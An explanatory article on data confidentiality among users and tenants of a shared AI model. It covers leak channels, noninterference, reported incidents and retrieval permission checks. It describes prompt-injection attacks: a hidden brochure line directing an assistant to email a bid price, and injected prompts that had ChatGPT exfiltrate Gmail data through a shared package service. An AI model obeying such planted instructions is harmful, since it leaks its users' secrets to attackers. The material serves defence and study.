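# Keeping Secrets Between Users and Organizations That Share One AI Model

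## What users of one model share, and what counts as a leak

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Running one takes expensive hardware, so a company that sells an AI assistant seldom gives each customer a private copy. Instead, thousands of people share one copy on one set of machines, and some of them have information that others must not learn. The users might include law firms on opposite sides of a case, or a manager and the staff whose pay the manager sets. Confidentiality here means that what one party types, or stores where the assistant can read it, does not reach another party who has no right to it.

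Engineers call a customer on shared infrastructure a tenant. A tenant is usually an organization and may contain many users. Principal is a broader term for any person or organization that the system acts for and whose information it may have to protect. A company is a principal, and so is each employee who has information to keep from coworkers.

Suppose companies A and B are bidding against each other to rebuild a harbour, and both subscribe to the same assistant. Someone at A has typed "Our bid for the harbour contract is $41.7 million," which B would like to read. Access also differs within A. The HR director may see every salary but not the bid, while an engineer working on the bid may see no salary but their own. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on almost the same pair: an engineer asks about possible salary cuts, an HR director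 asks for total salary spending, and the assistant has to answer the director and refuse the engineer.

Providers mostly build for the boundary between A and B, since they tell customers apart by account. That boundary doesn't separate the director from the engineer, who may well share an account. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, add that resellers and relay services often put many unrelated clients behind a single account, so even A and B could look like one customer to the company running the model.

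### Why the model alone carries nothing between requests

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and answering a question does not change them. The probability of each possible answer depends on those weights and on the context, which is all the text the model reads when producing the answer. If the model was not trained on user A's sentence and it is not in user B's context, B is as likely to receive any given answer as if A had never typed the sentence.

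A chat feels continuous because software sends the earlier messages again with every new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the caller supplies the full history each time. With a beta feature called "message threads", Anthropic stores the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. The model still works from a context that software has put together, whether the caller or Anthropic stores the history.

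*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a design in which several companies use the same model, and it focuses on controlling the model's context. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its context, so isolation has to happen before the prompt is assembled. They acknowledge that the design does not cover what the model learned in training.

Servers compute many users' requests together in batches, and rounding can differ slightly depending on which requests share a batch. Sun and Xiao therefore list batch-invariant arithmetic among the conditions for a server that leaks exactly nothing. For practical purposes, though, a model with fixed weights retains nothing from earlier users' requests, so a leak requires some other component to carry the information.

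### One sentence and the components that can carry it

A's sentence is first stored in the saved conversation, which the application has to keep between messages. If the software mixes up users' records, the wrong person gets the whole conversation. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found a flaw of this sort in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. One logged-in client could restore another's saved conversation state, and the attack worked in all 200 controlled trials.

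Suppose next that the engineer puts the sentence in a memo, and that the assistant uses retrieval: before the model answers, software searches a document index and adds the passages it finds to the context. One index may hold the documents of many tenants, or of many departments with different rights. An access control list (ACL) records which people or groups may read each document, but search engines rank passages by how well they match the question, regardless of the ACL. If B asks what competitors are likely to bid for the harbour, A's memo is close to the best possible match. Arceo and Narsing state a rule that ordinary search lacks: a passage may enter the context only if its relevance to the query exceeds a threshold *and* the policy permits this user to read it. When they ran a shared index without the permission check, 98 to 100 percent of their probes retrieved another tenant's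 data.

Persistent memory consists of notes that an assistant stores after one conversation and reads in later ones. A note that the company is bidding $41.7 million saves the engineer some typing next week. But if the whole office shares the memory, the assistant may also reveal the bid to the HR director when answering an unrelated question.

A prompt cache stores the intermediate results that the model computed for the opening of a prompt, rather than readable text, and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. These results are known as key and value tensors (hence "KV cache"). According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's cache consists of these tensors and cryptographic hashes, which stay in memory until they expire. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a cache shared by all tenants is dangerous because the serving software computes the lookup key from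 the text alone, regardless of who sent it. If B submits a prompt that opens with exactly the same text as A's, B's request reuses A's saved work and the reply starts sooner. From the faster reply, B can infer that someone has already sent that text, even without seeing A's prompt. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers now confine their caches to one organization, workspace or account, partly for this reason.

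Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private dataset, puts the sentence into the weights themselves. Providers commonly keep one base model and load a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each customer or purpose; *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes deployments with thousands of adapters on a single base. If A's memo was in the training data for A's adapter, anyone whose questions reach that adapter, including the HR director, may be able to recover the price. If the provider trained the shared base on its customers' conversations, anyone who uses the model may be able to recover it. Training methods such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the model, can reduce the risk but somewhat lower the model's quality.

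Users may also share the assistant's tools. An assistant may query databases, read calendars or run code in a sandbox, which is a disposable computer. Arceo and Narsing point out that assistants often call tools with their own credentials instead of those of the person asking, so an engineer who cannot open the payroll database may be able to get into it through the assistant. Sandboxes can also leak data. If A's analyst runs a cost model in a sandbox and the provider then gives that sandbox to B without wiping the disk, A's spreadsheet is still on it.

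Saved conversations, retrieval, memory and tools can all leak user A's text in the same way, by putting it into a context that produces an answer someone else will read. A model fine-tuned on A's text can leak it without this step, because the text is already in the weights. A shared prompt cache changes only the timing of user B's answer, not its wording. Even good controls on what enters the context therefore don't prevent leaks through fine-tuned adapters or caches.

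B can also try to get A's own assistant to send out the secret. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as untrusted content that enters the prompt and overrides or subverts the intended instructions. B might send A a brochure containing a line in white type that tells any assistant reading it to include the current bid price in its reply to the sender. This attack doesn't need a shared index or cache. A's employee is authorized to open the brochure, and the assistant is authorized to read the price. If the model follows the planted line, it emails the price to B.

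Inside A the problem can be worse, because the secret and the person who shouldn't see it may be in the same conversation. Yang and colleagues observe that today's chat formats have a single "user" role. When the director and the engineer write in the same channel, the software joins their messages into one user turn and marks the speakers only by name in the text. The model has to work out from those names who may see what. Whether the engineer learns a salary then depends on the model's discretion, meaning its own decision to withhold information it can see.

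### Four kinds of leak

The plainest kind of leak is verbatim disclosure, as when B's answer contains "$41.7 million". It is also the easiest to catch, because a filter can compare outgoing text with a list of protected strings.

Paraphrase defeats such a filter. For example, "a little under forty-two million" gives B everything it needs without repeating a figure from the original. A translation also gets past the filter, as does a table that gives the price as a cost per metre of quay.

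The third kind is inference from behavior, in which a user works out the secret from how the assistant acts, although the answer never states it in any form. For example, B asks the assistant to review B's draft bid of $43 million, and the assistant, with A's memo in its context, suggests a lower figure. A refusal can reveal just as much. If the assistant freely discusses the pay outlook for most departments but declines for one, the engineer can infer the secret from the refusal.

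The last kind is membership, where an attacker learns whether a particular text or record is present in an index, a memory, a cache or a training set. This can reveal a secret even though the attacker must already know the text to ask about it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. If a model was trained on data from patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Similarly, finding that A has any document on the harbour would confirm to B that A is in the race.

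An attacker can also use membership tests for extraction, which means recovering content they did not know. Suppose B is sure that A's price is a multiple of $100,000 between $40.0 million and $49.9 million. That leaves 100 candidate sentences, and if B can test each for membership, B can find the price. Membership tests do not always make extraction possible, however. Sun and Xiao note that in a prompt cache, the victim's entry must survive many tests. Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker who can infer a missing attribute of a training record can also infer membership, but they had no matching result for the converse. Extraction is easiest for short secrets with few plausible values, such as prices, salaries and yes-or-no decisions.

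### Noninterference

A definition that covers all four kinds cannot be a list of forbidden strings. Computer security settled on a definition called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference* explain it for two groups of users, one of which holds secrets. The secret-holding group does not interfere with the other if deleting all of its commands from any possible sequence of commands leaves the other group's observations unchanged.

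Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes this as an equation. For any history α and any action *a* by party *v*,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

where s₀ is the starting state, run gives the state that a history leads to, and purge deletes the actions of everyone who must not influence *v*. Rushby also explains why it is worth having a definition of this form alongside access control. An access rule describes a mechanism, so it gives no guidance where that mechanism proves inadequate, and it is easy to build a system that obeys the letter of the rule and is plainly insecure. Noninterference says what must be true of the outputs and leaves the mechanism open.

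Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, and a language model is not: the same question can draw different answers. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. For every pair of secrets *s* and *s′* that A might hold, and every possible observation *o*,

Pr[B observes o | A holds s] = Pr[B observes o | A holds s′]

In words, the distribution of everything B observes is the same whichever secret A holds. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong show in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* why it is not enough to check which outputs are possible. Their example program reads a secret number. If the number is even, it prints 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 otherwise; if the number is odd, it prints 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Both outputs are possible in either case, so the program passes a test that checks only for possible outputs, but a single output nearly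 always reveals whether the secret is odd or even.

The definition depends heavily on what "everything B observes" includes. In O'Neill and colleagues' basic model, users see inputs and outputs but not when they happen. Sun and Xiao, who apply noninterference to servers for language models, include the content and arrival time of every piece of text, the usage figures, the bill and any rejected request. A strict test would require B to observe no difference if all of A's actions were deleted. Hardly any shared server could pass, because deleting them would free up the machine and speed up B's replies. Sun and Xiao instead keep A's traffic and replace the secret text with an equally long text that A shares with nobody. Under their definition, B is allowed to learn that A is busy, but not what A is writing about.

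Under this definition, if the assistant makes up a price for B that happens to match A's bid of $41.7 million, nothing has leaked, provided it would have produced that figure just as often had A bid something else. Even a polite refusal is a leak if its likelihood depends on A's secret.

It is also too strict for ordinary business, where some information is meant to flow. For example, A's finance office may publish a total wage bill, to which every salary contributes. Rushby's report deals with policies of this kind, in which information may pass from one party to another only through a named intermediary, such as an officer who clears documents for release. The theory of contextual integrity addresses the separate question of whether a given release is proper, by judging flows of information against the norms of their setting.

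### Measuring a leak

Real systems rarely meet the definition exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. Yeom and colleagues set up the measurement as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets an item from the training set or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = Pr[attacker answers "present" | present] − Pr[attacker answers "present" | absent]

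With a fair coin this equals twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1.

Suppose a tester puts A's sentence in the shared system in 100 trials and leaves it out in another 100. The attacker answers "present" in 90 trials with the sentence and 20 without it. The advantage is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The attacker was right in 170 of 200 trials, or 85 percent, and 2 × 0.85 − 1 also gives 0.70. An attacker who always answers "present" would catch every true case but have an advantage of 0, so a detection rate alone means little.

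With an advantage of 0.70, one round of tests narrows down the possible prices but does not let B identify the true one. Of the 100 candidate sentences, one is true and 99 are false. Testing each sentence once flags about 20 of the false ones and has a 90 percent chance of flagging the true one. If B can repeat the tests and the errors are independent, about four false sentences will be flagged both times, and the true one has an 81 percent chance of being flagged both times. Because an attacker with a moderate advantage can learn more by trying again, a figure for a single attempt needs to be reported with the number of attempts permitted.

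Noninterference means that no attacker has an advantage above 0. O'Neill and colleagues' program falls far short of this because an observer who takes a printed 0 to mean "even" has an advantage of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Sun and Xiao measured about the same advantage on real serving software with a shared prompt cache. On a machine running at up to half its capacity, an attacker could use one probe to detect whether a text of 256 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one) was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98.

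A low advantage, however, protects more than membership. Sun and Xiao prove that if the server reads content only through cache lookups, a limit on the membership advantage also limits what an attacker can gain by choosing among candidates of equal length. If the 100 prices are equally likely and differ within one block of the cached text, and the advantage is at most 0.01, then B has at most about a 3 percent chance of naming the right price, compared with 1 percent for a blind guess. This is a good reason to treat membership as the basic test, at least for caches. The proof does not extend to a retrieval index or a memory, where the model reads the text itself.

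### Why blocking direct reads is not enough

Preventing B from opening anything of A's is not enough to prevent leaks. Lampson (1973) explained why in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, using the example of a customer who hands data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. Access controls can keep the service away from files the customer did not offer, but they cannot stop it from passing on the data it needs for the job. The confinement problem is to constrain a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

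Lampson listed several ways a service can leak a user's data. It can remember the data until the service's owner calls it, write the data to a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill. It can also open and close a file that the owner is trying to open, so that each success or failure conveys one bit. Or it can vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson noted that coding makes this last route reliable with any nonzero effect on performance, however small. He sorted the routes into three classes, and each has a counterpart in a shared assistant.

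| Class of channel | Lampson's examples | In the assistant that A and B share |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Permanent and temporary files, file locks | Document index, persistent memory, files left in a sandbox |
| Legitimate | The bill | The answer itself, usage figures, the bill |
| Covert | Effect on system load | Response time |

The model is in the same position as Lampson's service. It has to read the price to help A with the bid, so every ACL rightly permits the read, and the question is where the information can go afterwards. Lampson assumed a hostile program that encodes data on purpose. A language model can also leak data by accident, and an outsider can use prompt injection to cause a leak deliberately.

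Lampson's remedies still describe the main options. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. A model with fixed weights meets this requirement, but an assistant with persistent memory does not. Every program it calls, including search indexes and tools, must also be trustworthy or confined. The caller must be able to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, even if the system has to slow the program down to ensure this. Where that is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity and accepting a small leak.

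Lost performance has been the obstacle ever since. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as lecture notes from Purdue University summarize his argument. Current advice also deals with the first two kinds of channel more fully than with covert ones. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant and that the model, the retriever and the cache all check it before they serve any data. If every component complies, B cannot fetch A's memo or reuse A's cached work, though B can still notice that the machine is busy.

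### Other users, the provider and thieves

Lampson's note concerns leaks to the owner of the service, which in the harbour example would be the assistant's provider, rather than leaks to B. A company that does not want the provider to read its data can negotiate how long the provider keeps prompts, or run a model on its own machines, but neither step separates one user from another. Anthropic's assurance that it does not store prompts in its cache limits what the provider retains, but it would not protect A if B could time responses from that same cache. A model on A's own server still has both the director and the engineer as users. Ibrahim and colleagues found their flaw in the kind of software that people run locally for privacy.

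Theft of a database by an outsider is a separate problem. Encrypted disks and well-guarded passwords are the usual protection against it, but they do not help against B, a paying customer who asks a question, because the assistant's own software decrypts the index for each search.

Researchers draw these lines in different places, and their results depend on where they draw them. Arceo and Narsing exclude staff with access to the infrastructure and compromised servers, which is reasonable for a study of leaks between tenants. They also exclude timing and cache side channels, though a rival tenant can measure response times. Their finding that permission checks eliminated leakage between tenants therefore applies only to what retrieval returned, not to how long it took. Ibrahim and colleagues do test timing. For those tests, they assume an attacker with the same access as B, who has a valid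 login and the published interface but no access to the server's memory or disk.

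## Recorded incidents, and how a leak is told from an invention

In the best-documented cases, a fault in the ordinary software around the model sent one user's data to another, without any attacker. The quality of the evidence depends on who found the fault. A vendor can search its own server logs, and a security researcher can test the service with accounts they control, but an ordinary user rarely has more than a screenshot. Some exposures involve no such fault. Workplace assistants find documents that their owners shared too widely, and the South Korean chatbot Iruda repeated private messages from its training data.

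### Faults that vendors confirmed

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of another user's conversations in their own chat history. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a temporary store. The servers reused a pool of connections to the store, each with one queue for requests and another for replies. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the next request on that connection could receive that reply. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person.

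The same fault exposed billing details, including names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI estimated that it may have exposed the details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The window began when a server change caused a spike in cancelled requests. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because to see someone else's, a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

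A fault at Google in September 2025 worked in much the same way, except that it misdirected the models' answers. Google sells access to other companies' models through an interface then called the Vertex AI API. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some of the proxies that relay this traffic mishandled requests containing a particular header, so they sent the answer to one request as the answer to a later one. The fault affected Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and several other models, but not Google's own Gemini. Google discovered it on September 23 and finished fixing it on September 28. It rated the severity as medium and wrote that "a limited amount" of responses had been misdirected, without giving a number.

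Both systems apparently relied on replies arriving in the same order as requests, so a single error was enough to send one user's data to the next. OpenAI later added a check that data returned from the store belongs to the user who requested it. The models caused neither leak, and training them to be more discreet would not have helped.

A fault in a connector made by Asana, a project management software company, may have let users see other organizations' data. The connector lets AI applications query a customer's Asana data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana launched the connector on May 1, 2025, discovered the fault on June 4, and kept the connector offline from June 5 to June 17. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among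 the data that users at other organizations might have seen. Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers.

In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information", which leaves open whether anyone saw it. Any exposure was limited to each user's access scope, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana's incident report did not describe the coding error, according to Lyons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the connector confused two customers' logins, their stored results or something else.

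Even less is public about Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. On December 12, 2024, according to Wikipedia, some of its users found themselves in strangers' accounts. Tangermann, in *Controversial Chatbot Company Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each ...*, reported that they could see chat histories, personas and identifying information. A spokesperson told Tangermann that the company had become "aware of an issue on the platform" and had quickly corrected it, but did not say what caused it or how many users it affected. One user said that people who landed in a particular stranger's account and tried to delete it deleted their own instead. If so, the service was displaying one account while acting on another, which would suggest that it had mixed up stored pages or data rather than logins.

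### What researchers demonstrated

Researchers sometimes find such a fault before it is known to have harmed anyone. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, told Meta on December 26, 2024 that users of its Meta AI chatbot could obtain other users' prompts and the answers. Meta fixed the flaw on January 24, 2025, according to *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (Tom's Guide, 2025). It is unclear how long the flaw had existed.

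Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a more elaborate route between ChatGPT accounts. It published the finding on September 8, 2026, in a report that OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) summarizes under the same title. ChatGPT runs code in a type of sandbox called a container. Containers belonging to different accounts cannot contact each other, and none has direct internet access. When they needed to install software, OpenAI had them all fetch it from one internal package service.

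That service had a feature for attaching notes to the items it stored. Any container could write a note and any other container could read it, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Check Point wrote text from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. When the data was too long for one note, the researchers split it up and reassembled it at the other end.

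An attacker could get the victim's data from the package service only if something on the victim's side wrote it there. Check Point used prompt injection to make this happen. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026), the victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured) with the instruction hidden in its settings. The prompt made ChatGPT check the package service for commands. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, carried out the hidden command with the victim's permissions, and left the result in the package service for the attacker to collect. In the demonstration, the result was email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The victim's only clue was a label next to the answer,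 and according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), ChatGPT had already read the data by the time the label was recorded.

OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the package service. The tests ran between two separate accounts, and Gulf News cautions that they do not mean attackers are secretly reading everyone's ChatGPT account. However, medianet reports that Check Point said the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, originated in the same internal service. Removing the service closed this route, but an injected instruction can also send data out by another. According to eSecurity Planet, in September 2025 the security firm Radware used a malicious email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send a user's Gmail data to an outside server.

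A similar-sounding problem with Meta's Muse agent came to light in October 2026, but the separation between accounts had not failed. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, explains that when a user shared a conversation, Muse generated a web address containing the chat's title and random characters. Anyone with the address could open the page. The security firm Claroc searched a dataset of web addresses people had visited and found more than 6,800 of these links with a single query. Some of the pages contained loan applications and bank transactions. The users had created the links themselves, though many presumably expected only the recipient to read the page. Meta told reporters that it had shut the feature off.

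### Reports from users alone

Other reports lack confirmation from a vendor or a researcher, and their evidence often fits a harmless explanation too. In *Critical*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a deleted prompt from Google's AI Studio reappearing in a different Google account. The user offers screenshots, a file log and a video. These may well show that the same text was in both accounts, but the user could open both of them, and the two links in the post are numbered the way Google numbers multiple accounts signed in on one browser. A mix-up between one person's two accounts would be a fault, but it would not have shown a stranger anything.

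The forum post *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request* describes more careful checks for other causes. The poster, who was using Gemini to analyze stocks, checked that their own software was not reusing stored answers and that Gemini was running at a setting where its wording should vary from one call to the next. But the example compares two of the poster's own requests about the same stock, made less than two hours apart, so even if text did carry over, it stayed within one customer's traffic.

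Character.AI users have also complained of strangers' messages appearing in the middle of their chats. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Glitch Lets Users See Other People's Chats* collects posts about role-plays that changed abruptly and characters nobody recognized. After the fault of December 2024, these users had some reason to suspect a leak. But the service uses its model to generate fictional characters and dialogue, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a real person typed it.

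### The ChatGPT report of August 2026

The same doubt applies to a much more serious report, disclosed in August 2026 by Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for people who find security flaws. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and received detailed medical information that had not come from Uzonyi's account or uploads. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) maintains that the information was another user's real record.

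A reviewer closed the first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a follow-up, which the program marked as a duplicate, and then a third report. OpenAI eventually reopened the case, rated it P1 (critical), and paid $2,000. The third report's title mentions prompt injection, but Uzonyi later wrote that the term was a mistake and that no malicious instruction was involved.

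OpenAI acknowledged less than Uzonyi claimed. The company said that a broader review had validated an underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions", and that it had addressed it. It acknowledged that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation, but did not confirm that the information was authentic, belonged to another user, or included any personal or health information. Uzonyi's abstract nevertheless describes the data as "later confirmed by the vendor to be authentic", and the conclusion treats the exposure of a real patient's record as established, although the chronology in the same document contradicts both.

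The critical rating is some evidence for Uzonyi's view, since a company would be unlikely to give it to a fault that could only produce nonsense. But OpenAI may have been rating what the fault could have exposed, rather than what Uzonyi saw. The fault could also have dropped part of a conversation or file, and the model could then have filled the gap with a made-up record. OpenAI has not published the cause, so it is not publicly known which of these happened.

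Uzonyi offers two guesses about the mechanism. In the first, the server confuses two entries in its prompt cache and continues from another user's saved state. A shared cache normally leaks information through timing, but here the other user's text would affect the wording of the answer. This is plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues restored another client's saved state in llama.cpp. In the second, a search over uploaded files runs without the filter that restricts it to the user's own. Uzonyi notes that the output looked like structured data from a file, which would fit a search failure, but ran no controlled tests to distinguish the two.

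### Evidence that separates a leak from an invention

Medical records follow a standard form, so a model trained on many of them can invent a name, a birth date and a diagnosis that fit together. If a real patient's record enters the context by mistake, the model reproduces it by the same process of text prediction, and the user can't easily tell the real record from an invented one. The ChatGPT fault of 2023 did not have this problem, because the software displayed saved chat titles and card details without using a model to generate new text. Google's fault in 2025 probably did, because a customer who received someone else's answer could easily have assumed that the model had misunderstood the question.

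Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. In symbols,

odds of a leak after the evidence = odds before × Pr[evidence | leak] / Pr[evidence | invention]

Detail in a record does little to change these odds, because models invent it so readily. Uzonyi's report warns that models can produce content that is highly specific and entirely fabricated, but it also argues that it would be unusual for a model to make up a coherent set of names, dates and diagnostic codes. Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer who sees such details have someone check them against real records before closing the case. This is sensible even if the second claim is wrong and most of the records turn out to be invented.

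Failure to reproduce the output is also weak evidence. An invention may not recur, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but many real leaks won't recur either. The faults at OpenAI and Google depended on the timing or form of other requests, which the person who saw the result could not observe or repeat. If a fault affects one request in a million, a reviewer who repeats the prompt 1,000 times has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it again, and would need about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance.

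Matching the output against real records can be much stronger evidence, depending on what matches. Suppose a hospital group has one million patients and eight-digit record numbers, of which there are 100 million. A random number will belong to a real patient one time in 100, so a match on the number alone proves little. If the output also gives that patient's correct birth date, which a random guess would get right about one time in 30,000, the chance of an accidental match falls to roughly one in three million. A match with Company A's bid for the harbour would be much weaker evidence, because with only 100 plausible prices, an invented bid would equal the real one about one time in 100.

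A match shows that the record is real, but not how it reached the user. The model might have memorized it in training or found it on a public web page. Investigators can check this in the server logs, if the logs record exactly what the model received for that request. If another account's file was in the context, the answer leaked it. If nothing resembling the record was there, the text came from the model's weights, either invented or memorized.

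The logs have to record the data the software received, not just the data it requested. In the 2023 fault, OpenAI's servers requested the right user's information and received somebody else's, so a log of requests alone would have looked normal. OpenAI had to combine several sources of data to identify the people affected, and it improved its logging afterwards. Outside researchers can't see any of this data. Uzonyi infers that OpenAI compared the output with its internal logs before reopening the case, but OpenAI has not said so.

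Testers who control both accounts can avoid the problem by planting a marker, a random string that exists nowhere else. There are about 10³¹ possible strings of 20 letters and digits, so if the tester puts one in account A and it turns up in account B, the model did not invent it. If the tester generated the string that morning, the model cannot have learned it in training. Check Point's basic test was of this kind, because the researchers knew what they had written from one container before they read it from the other. A marker cannot help explain an incident that happened before it was planted. Testers can also miss a leak if the model paraphrases the text around the marker, so they might also plant a made-up fact, such as the price of a project that doesn't exist.

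### What incident lists cannot show about frequency

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often data crosses between accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has an entry on the Meta AI flaw that links to news stories about it. A fault gets into a list like this only if somebody notices it and a journalist writes about it. Google announced its misrouted answers in a customer bulletin, which fewer people read than the news. Bug-bounty rules can also delay publication. For a time, OpenAI allowed the researcher Uzonyi to disclose only having submitted a report and received an award.

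Leaks are hard to recognize, which distorts the count in both directions. People who receive a stranger's text may dismiss it as the model's invention and never report it, while others report inventions as leaks. Past faults can also be impossible to reconstruct. OpenAI thought a few confirmation emails might have gone to the wrong people before March 20, 2023, but had not confirmed any instances.

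The numbers that companies publish are hard to compare. OpenAI's 1.2 percent counts subscribers whose billing details might have been visible during a nine-hour period and leaves out people whose chat titles were shown to other users. Asana's figure of about 1,000 customers would be less than 1 percent of the more than 130,000 companies that use its software, a total given in CCStartup's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). The fault could affect only customers that used the connector, and their risk may have been far higher. Comparing vendors by their number of known incidents would also penalize the ones that look for faults and publish what they find.

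Regular testing would give a better estimate. Uzonyi recommends that vendors run automatic queries on their live systems to check whether one customer's data turns up for another. Planted markers would make the results unambiguous. If a vendor ran three million independent checks and found no marker in the wrong account, it could be about 95 percent confident that the leak rate was below one in a million. That figure would apply only to the kinds of request tested, so a vendor that left out streaming requests would have missed the fault at Google.

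## Shared document indexes and retrieval

Planted markers work especially well on document search, because a tester can inspect the passages the search returned without waiting for the model to repeat them. An assistant that uses retrieval needs an index, which software prepares in advance by splitting each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, then converts each passage into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores each vector with the passage's text and some metadata, such as the owner and the ACL.

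When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector *q*. The search then ranks each passage's vector *d* by its cosine similarity to *q*:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a memo at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 to a canteen menu at (−0.6, 0.8). The search returns the *k* most similar passages, and software copies their text into the context along with the question. Comparing the question with millions of vectors is slow, so large indexes usually link each vector to some of its neighbors, and the search follows these links towards the closest match.

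The search ranking does not account for the access control list (ACL), so developers have to add a permission check. Where they place the check affects both what leaks and how well the search works.

### Where the permission check can go

Suppose the provider keeps A's and B's documents in one index, and B asks what competitors are likely to bid for the harbour. The search returns the three best passages (*k* = 3).

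| Passage | Owner | Similarity to B's question |
|---|---|---|
| "Our bid for the harbour contract is $41.7 million" | A | 0.91 |
| Cost estimate for the quay wall | A | 0.87 |
| Notes on rivals' earlier harbour bids | B | 0.84 |
| Minutes of a meeting about the bid | A | 0.80 |
| Draft bid of $43 million | B | 0.76 |
| Summary of the tender rules | B | 0.70 |

If the software doesn't check permissions, the first three passages enter the context and the model can tell B what A is bidding. If the software filters after the search, it discards A's two passages from those three and leaves the model with only B's notes. The model doesn't get B's draft bid and summary of the rules, which are relevant and permitted, because the search didn't return them. If the software filters before or during the search, it excludes A's passages and the search returns all three of B's. A separate index for B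 gives the same result.

The shortage gets worse as other tenants add documents. Arceo and Narsing measured it with Recall@5, the share of the relevant permitted passages that appear among the first five results. When the system filtered results after the search, Recall@5 fell from 1.000 in an index of 100 passages to 0.002 in one of 50,000. Developers can fetch more passages, such as the best 100, and filter those, but this fails if A owns more than 100 passages that match better.

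B can also learn something about A when results are filtered after the search. If A deleted its documents, B's search would return three passages instead of one, so B's results depend on what A has stored, which violates noninterference. B might notice that the assistant can't find B's own draft bid when asked about the harbour, and infer that someone else's documents are displacing it from the search results.

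A more basic objection is that the database has already returned the forbidden passage when the filter runs, so a single fault in the filter lets the passage reach the model. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as insufficient on its own. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defenses, cites one study in which this method exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent of queries. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, found that no forbidden passage got past their filter. Both results can be right if the study cited in the survey counted everything the database returned, before filtering.

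Filtering during the search avoids these problems if the database supports it and applies the filter correctly. It also slows searches only slightly, adding 5.5 milliseconds, or 1.9 percent, on Arceo and Narsing's own hardware. The provider's server has to apply the filter, because a user who controls the application could skip a check that runs there. The server must also match each login to its tenant, and users must not be able to change the ownership labels on documents.

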